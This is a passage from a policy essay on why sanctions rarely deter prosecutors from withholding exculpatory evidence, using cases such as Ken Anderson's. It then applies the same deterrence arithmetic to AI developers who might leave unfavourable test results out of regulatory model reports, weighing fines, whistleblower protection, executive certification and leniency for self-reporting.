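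Keenan and colleagues tested that assumption by surveying the disciplinary rules and practices of all fifty states, and concluded that the threat of discipline is weak. Many state systems focus on fee disputes and lawyers who neglect their clients. California courts found misconduct by prosecutors 707 times from 1997 to 2009. Of the 4,741 public disciplinary actions the state bar reported in that period, only six involved such misconduct.

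The people most likely to discover a violation also have reasons not to report it. A defence lawyer's complaint to the bar doesn't help the defendant's case, and it may antagonise a prosecutor the lawyer has to negotiate with for future clients. California law requires judges to report misconduct that leads them to reverse a conviction, but when the bar's chief trial lawyer checked about half of 54 reversals, he found no sign that any judge had reported the misconduct.

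Thompson's case shows that discipline can miss the people most responsible. By 2011 Louisiana had disciplined only one prosecutor over the hidden blood evidence, Michael Riehlmann, who had not worked on the case. A dying friend and colleague had confessed to him. Riehlmann kept the confession to himself for five years, but he was also the only prosecutor who ever reported it. The state's highest court publicly reprimanded him.

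### Two prosecutors on probation and one in jail

When prosecutors are disciplined, the process can be slow and the penalty mild. In 2009 Mary Chris Dobbie and Reagan Taylor prosecuted two inmates over a brawl at the jail in Washington, D.C. The security footage was unclear, so they relied on an officer, Angelo Childs, to identify the men. An internal report had found that Childs sprayed a handcuffed inmate with a chemical agent and then falsely accused him of assault.

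The prosecutors asked their supervisors for advice. One told them to disclose the report and then argue about whether the defence could use it. Another recommended giving it only to the judge and summarising it for the defence, which is what they did. Their summary left out the false accusation. Dobbie then faxed the judge only the first five of the report's ten pages, and the omitted facts began on the sixth. A jury convicted both men, and the judge sentenced each to more than five years.

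In 2014, an appeals court reversed a man's convictions because two prosecutors had committed a Brady violation, meaning they had failed to disclose evidence favourable to the defence. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals held in *In re Dobbie & In re Taylor* (2023) that both prosecutors had broken ethics rules. A disciplinary board had recommended suspending them for six months, and the court imposed that suspension but stayed all of it in favour of a year's probation. It cited their supervisors' bad advice, their clean records and lack of bad faith, and its duty to treat similar cases alike. That duty makes leniency hard to escape, because each mild sanction is a precedent for another.

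The best-known exception is Ken Anderson, who prosecuted Michael Morton in the case that led Texas to open its files. The evidence Anderson withheld included an account from Morton's young son, who saw the attack on his mother and said his father was not at home (Democracy Now!'s *Texas Prosecutor to Serve 10-Day Term for Hiding Evidence* (2013)). Anderson later became a judge.

After DNA evidence cleared Morton, another judge, Louis Sturns, held a special inquiry into Anderson's conduct. According to ABA Journal, Sturns said he could not think of "a more intentionally harmful act" than a prosecutor's choice to hide such evidence. Anderson then faced evidence-tampering charges, which carried up to ten years in prison, and a finding that he had lied to a judge before Morton's trial (Los Angeles Times' *Ex-prosecutor punished for withholding evidence in murder case* (2013)).

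Anderson settled in November 2013. Prosecutors dropped the tampering charges, and he gave up his law licence and accepted a ten-day jail sentence for contempt, of which he was to serve nine days (The Texas Tribune, 2013). He also had to pay $500 and do 500 hours of community service. Innocence Project's *Former Williamson County Prosecutor Ken Anderson Enters Plea to Contempt* (2013) says this may have been the first criminal punishment of an American prosecutor for withholding evidence.

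Nine days is about one day for every three years of the nearly 25 that Morton served. The punishment also came after Anderson had already had most of the career that a prosecutor might hope to protect by winning. A small chance of losing a licence 25 years later would probably not do much to deter an ambitious young prosecutor.

### Has any sanction changed what prosecutors do?

The investigation of the Ted Stevens prosecution is probably the best candidate for an example of sanctions working. After the misconduct became public, the Justice Department issued three internal memos on disclosure, appointed a permanent national coordinator and required yearly training. Kreag sees grounds for "cautious optimism" but says it's unclear how well these reforms have worked. Federal prosecutors did badly in the Garrett study, but many of the violations it counted must have happened before the reforms,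 so it can't settle whether they worked.

The reforms also followed an embarrassing investigation rather than a conviction. According to Steptoe's *The Due Process Protections Act*, the judge's investigator recommended against charging the prosecutors with criminal contempt because the judge had never issued an enforceable order telling them to comply with the Brady rule. The investigator and his law firm alone received nearly $1 million for the investigation.

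Congress tried to close this gap with the Due Process Protections Act of 2020. At the start of every federal criminal case, the judge must now issue an order confirming the prosecutor's duty to disclose and the possible consequences of a violation. The Act doesn't broaden the duty, but Washington Legal Foundation (2021) argues that it lays the groundwork for holding prosecutors in contempt.

How much an order helps depends on its wording. McGuireWoods' *Courts Adopt Different Approaches Implementing Due Process Protections Act* (2021) reported that in the Act's first five months, some judges merely repeated the rule's language. A prosecutor accused of violating such an order can still answer that the evidence did not seem material. Daily Journal's *Don't stifle Brady* proposes that judges routinely order prosecutors to disclose all favourable information, whether or not it is material. An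 order to hand over every record of payments to witnesses by 1 March would be easier still to enforce, because anyone could tell whether the prosecutor had obeyed it. Nobody seems to have measured whether either kind of order increases disclosure.

California chose a harsher penalty. A 2016 bill (*AB 1909*) made it a felony for prosecutors to withhold exculpatory evidence in bad faith, as it already was for police officers to tamper with evidence. Prosecutors can now go to prison for 16 months to three years. But as FindLaw quotes the law, they must act "intentionally and in bad faith", know that the evidence is relevant and material, and have a specific intent. Urhausen (2018) argues in *California's New Law Will Fail to Address the Larger Problem of Brady* that the statute won't solve the wider problem. The law can't reach a prosecutor who never saw the evidence or didn't recognise its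 importance.

There is no good evidence that sanctions have made prosecutors disclose more, but no state has punished prosecutors often enough to find out whether sanctions can work.

### Would harsher penalties help?

Economists often describe deterrence with a simple formula:

expected penalty = chance of detection × chance of punishment if detected × size of the penalty

To apply it to a prosecutor, suppose that the defence discovers 5% of withheld evidence, and that disbarment would cost the prosecutor $2 million in lifetime income. Both numbers are invented. In Garrett and Gershowitz's study, 44% of defendants from whom the prosecution had withheld favourable evidence won their claims. Suppose also that the bar then acts in 2% of cases, as in the older count of misconduct, and always disbars the prosecutor. The expected penalty is:

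5% × (44% × 2%) × $2 million = $880

Doubling the cost of disbarment would raise the expected penalty to only $1,760. If the penalty stayed the same size but the bar acted in half of the cases that defendants won, the expected penalty would be $22,000. Prosecutors may not know the odds of being disciplined, and someone who reads about Anderson may overestimate them.

A harsher penalty can also make punishment less likely. Keenan and colleagues think criminal charges are rare mostly because people consider them too severe for "technical" errors by lawyers in stressful jobs. If a penalty became ten times as harsh and authorities imposed it a tenth as often, the expected penalty would stay the same. It is also plausible that courts would hesitate to find a violation if doing so could send a colleague to prison, though this is harder to show than reluctance to bring charges. New York's experience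 points the same way, since legislators there softened the consequences of incomplete disclosure after judges began dismissing many more cases.

McAward calls attempts to punish bad faith "frustratingly unsuccessful" and would put more effort into preventing honest errors. But authorities have punished very few prosecutors, so that record doesn't show that deliberate concealment should go unpunished.

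### An AI fine against the cost of a delay

Suppose a developer finds an unfavourable result shortly before a launch. Reporting it would delay the launch by a month and cost the company $50 million. If the company leaves the result out, a regulator has a 10% chance of finding out and, if it does, a 50% chance of imposing the maximum fine. These numbers are assumptions. The maximum fine is $1 million in California. In the EU, it is $300 million for a company with $10 billion in turnover, treating a euro as a dollar.

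| | Expected fine | Share of the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|
| California, starting assumptions | $50,000 | 0.1% |
| California, detection and punishment both certain | $1 million | 2% |
| EU, starting assumptions | $15 million | 30% |
| EU, punishment certain once detected | $30 million | 60% |
| EU, chance of detection raised to 50% | $75 million | 150% |

In California the size of the fine matters most, because a company that cared only about money would leave the result out even if it knew the state would catch it. At the starting odds of getting caught, the fine would have to be $1 billion to make reporting the cheaper choice. California can fine a company for each violation, but it would have to prove 50 violations to match the cost of the delay. New York's higher limit for repeat violations would make little difference.

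In the EU the fine is already large, so detection matters most. Punishing every detected omission could at most double the expected fine, while better detection could raise it up to tenfold. The expected fine exceeds the cost of the delay once the regulator detects a third of these omissions.

These conclusions depend heavily on the assumed cost of delay. If reporting the result would cost the company only $5 million, the EU's fine would deter the company from withholding it at the starting odds, but California's still would not. If the result would embarrass the company but not delay anything, even a small fine might be enough.

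The formula also leaves out the business a company could lose if the public learned it had hidden something. Suppose exposure would cost it $200 million in lost customers, whether or not it was fined. At a 10% chance of detection, that adds $20 million to the expected cost of staying silent. At 50%, it adds $100 million, twice the cost of the delay. A company with a reputation to lose might therefore report honestly even in California, if it thought it was likely to be found out. California needs a larger fine, but both places would benefit from better detection.

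### Making discovery more likely inside a company

Employees often know about a bad result before any outsider could, and their complaints can help expose it, as an FBI agent's did in the Stevens case. Protecting whistleblowers from retaliation makes detection more likely without requiring a regulator to inspect anything.

Legal protection for employees who report an omitted result could have a large effect if many people know about the result. Suppose 50 employees have seen it, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting the omission. The chance that at least one does so is 39%. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 3%, the chance of at least one report rises to 78%. If only five people have seen the result, it is just 14% even with that protection. These figures are simplified, because real colleagues influence one another, but a company that wanted to hide a result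 would still have reason to keep the group small. The effect also depends on how many of those people the law protects. This is a weakness in SB 53, because an engineer who came across the result but did not belong to the safety staff it protects would have to rely on other laws.

A second method is to make a senior executive certify the report. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of every public company to certify its financial reports. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can face up to 20 years in prison. An AI law could require an executive to certify that a model report includes every result that crossed one of the company's thresholds.

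Certification would help with the problem in Dobbie and Taylor's case, where the supervisors' poor advice became a reason for leniency towards the people who followed it. An executive who has to sign can't so easily leave the decision to a subordinate. But if the certificate covers only what the executive knows, the executive has a reason not to ask about unfavourable results. The certificate should therefore also state that the executive asked each test team for those results, and the teams' written answers should be attached. For careless mistakes, a fine or a ban from senior posts may be a more credible threat than prison, which might bring back the reluctance to punish that has protected prosecutors.

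Leniency could lead developers to disclose results that no employee reports. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell analysed rules under which offenders who come forward pay roughly what they would pay on average if they stayed silent. Offenders then have no reason to hide, the rule deters them as much as before, and the regulator saves the effort of finding them.

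In the EU example, a company that stays silent faces an expected fine of $15 million. If the regulator charged $14 million for a voluntary correction, every company that considered only fines would come forward, compared with the one in ten that the regulator would catch on its own. In California, the charge would have to be below $50,000. Leniency therefore offers little unless companies already face a significant expected penalty for staying silent. A company that expects to lose customers after a public correction may need a larger discount, or permission to tell the regulator in confidence first.

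However, the same company could launch on time, confess the next day and pay $14 million to avoid a $50 million delay. To prevent this, the regulator could offer the discount only for corrections made before the launch. A company that discovers an honest omission later could have a few days to report it and add any missing safeguards. A permanent offer with a short deadline would give companies less reason to wait than a one-off amnesty like the EPA's.
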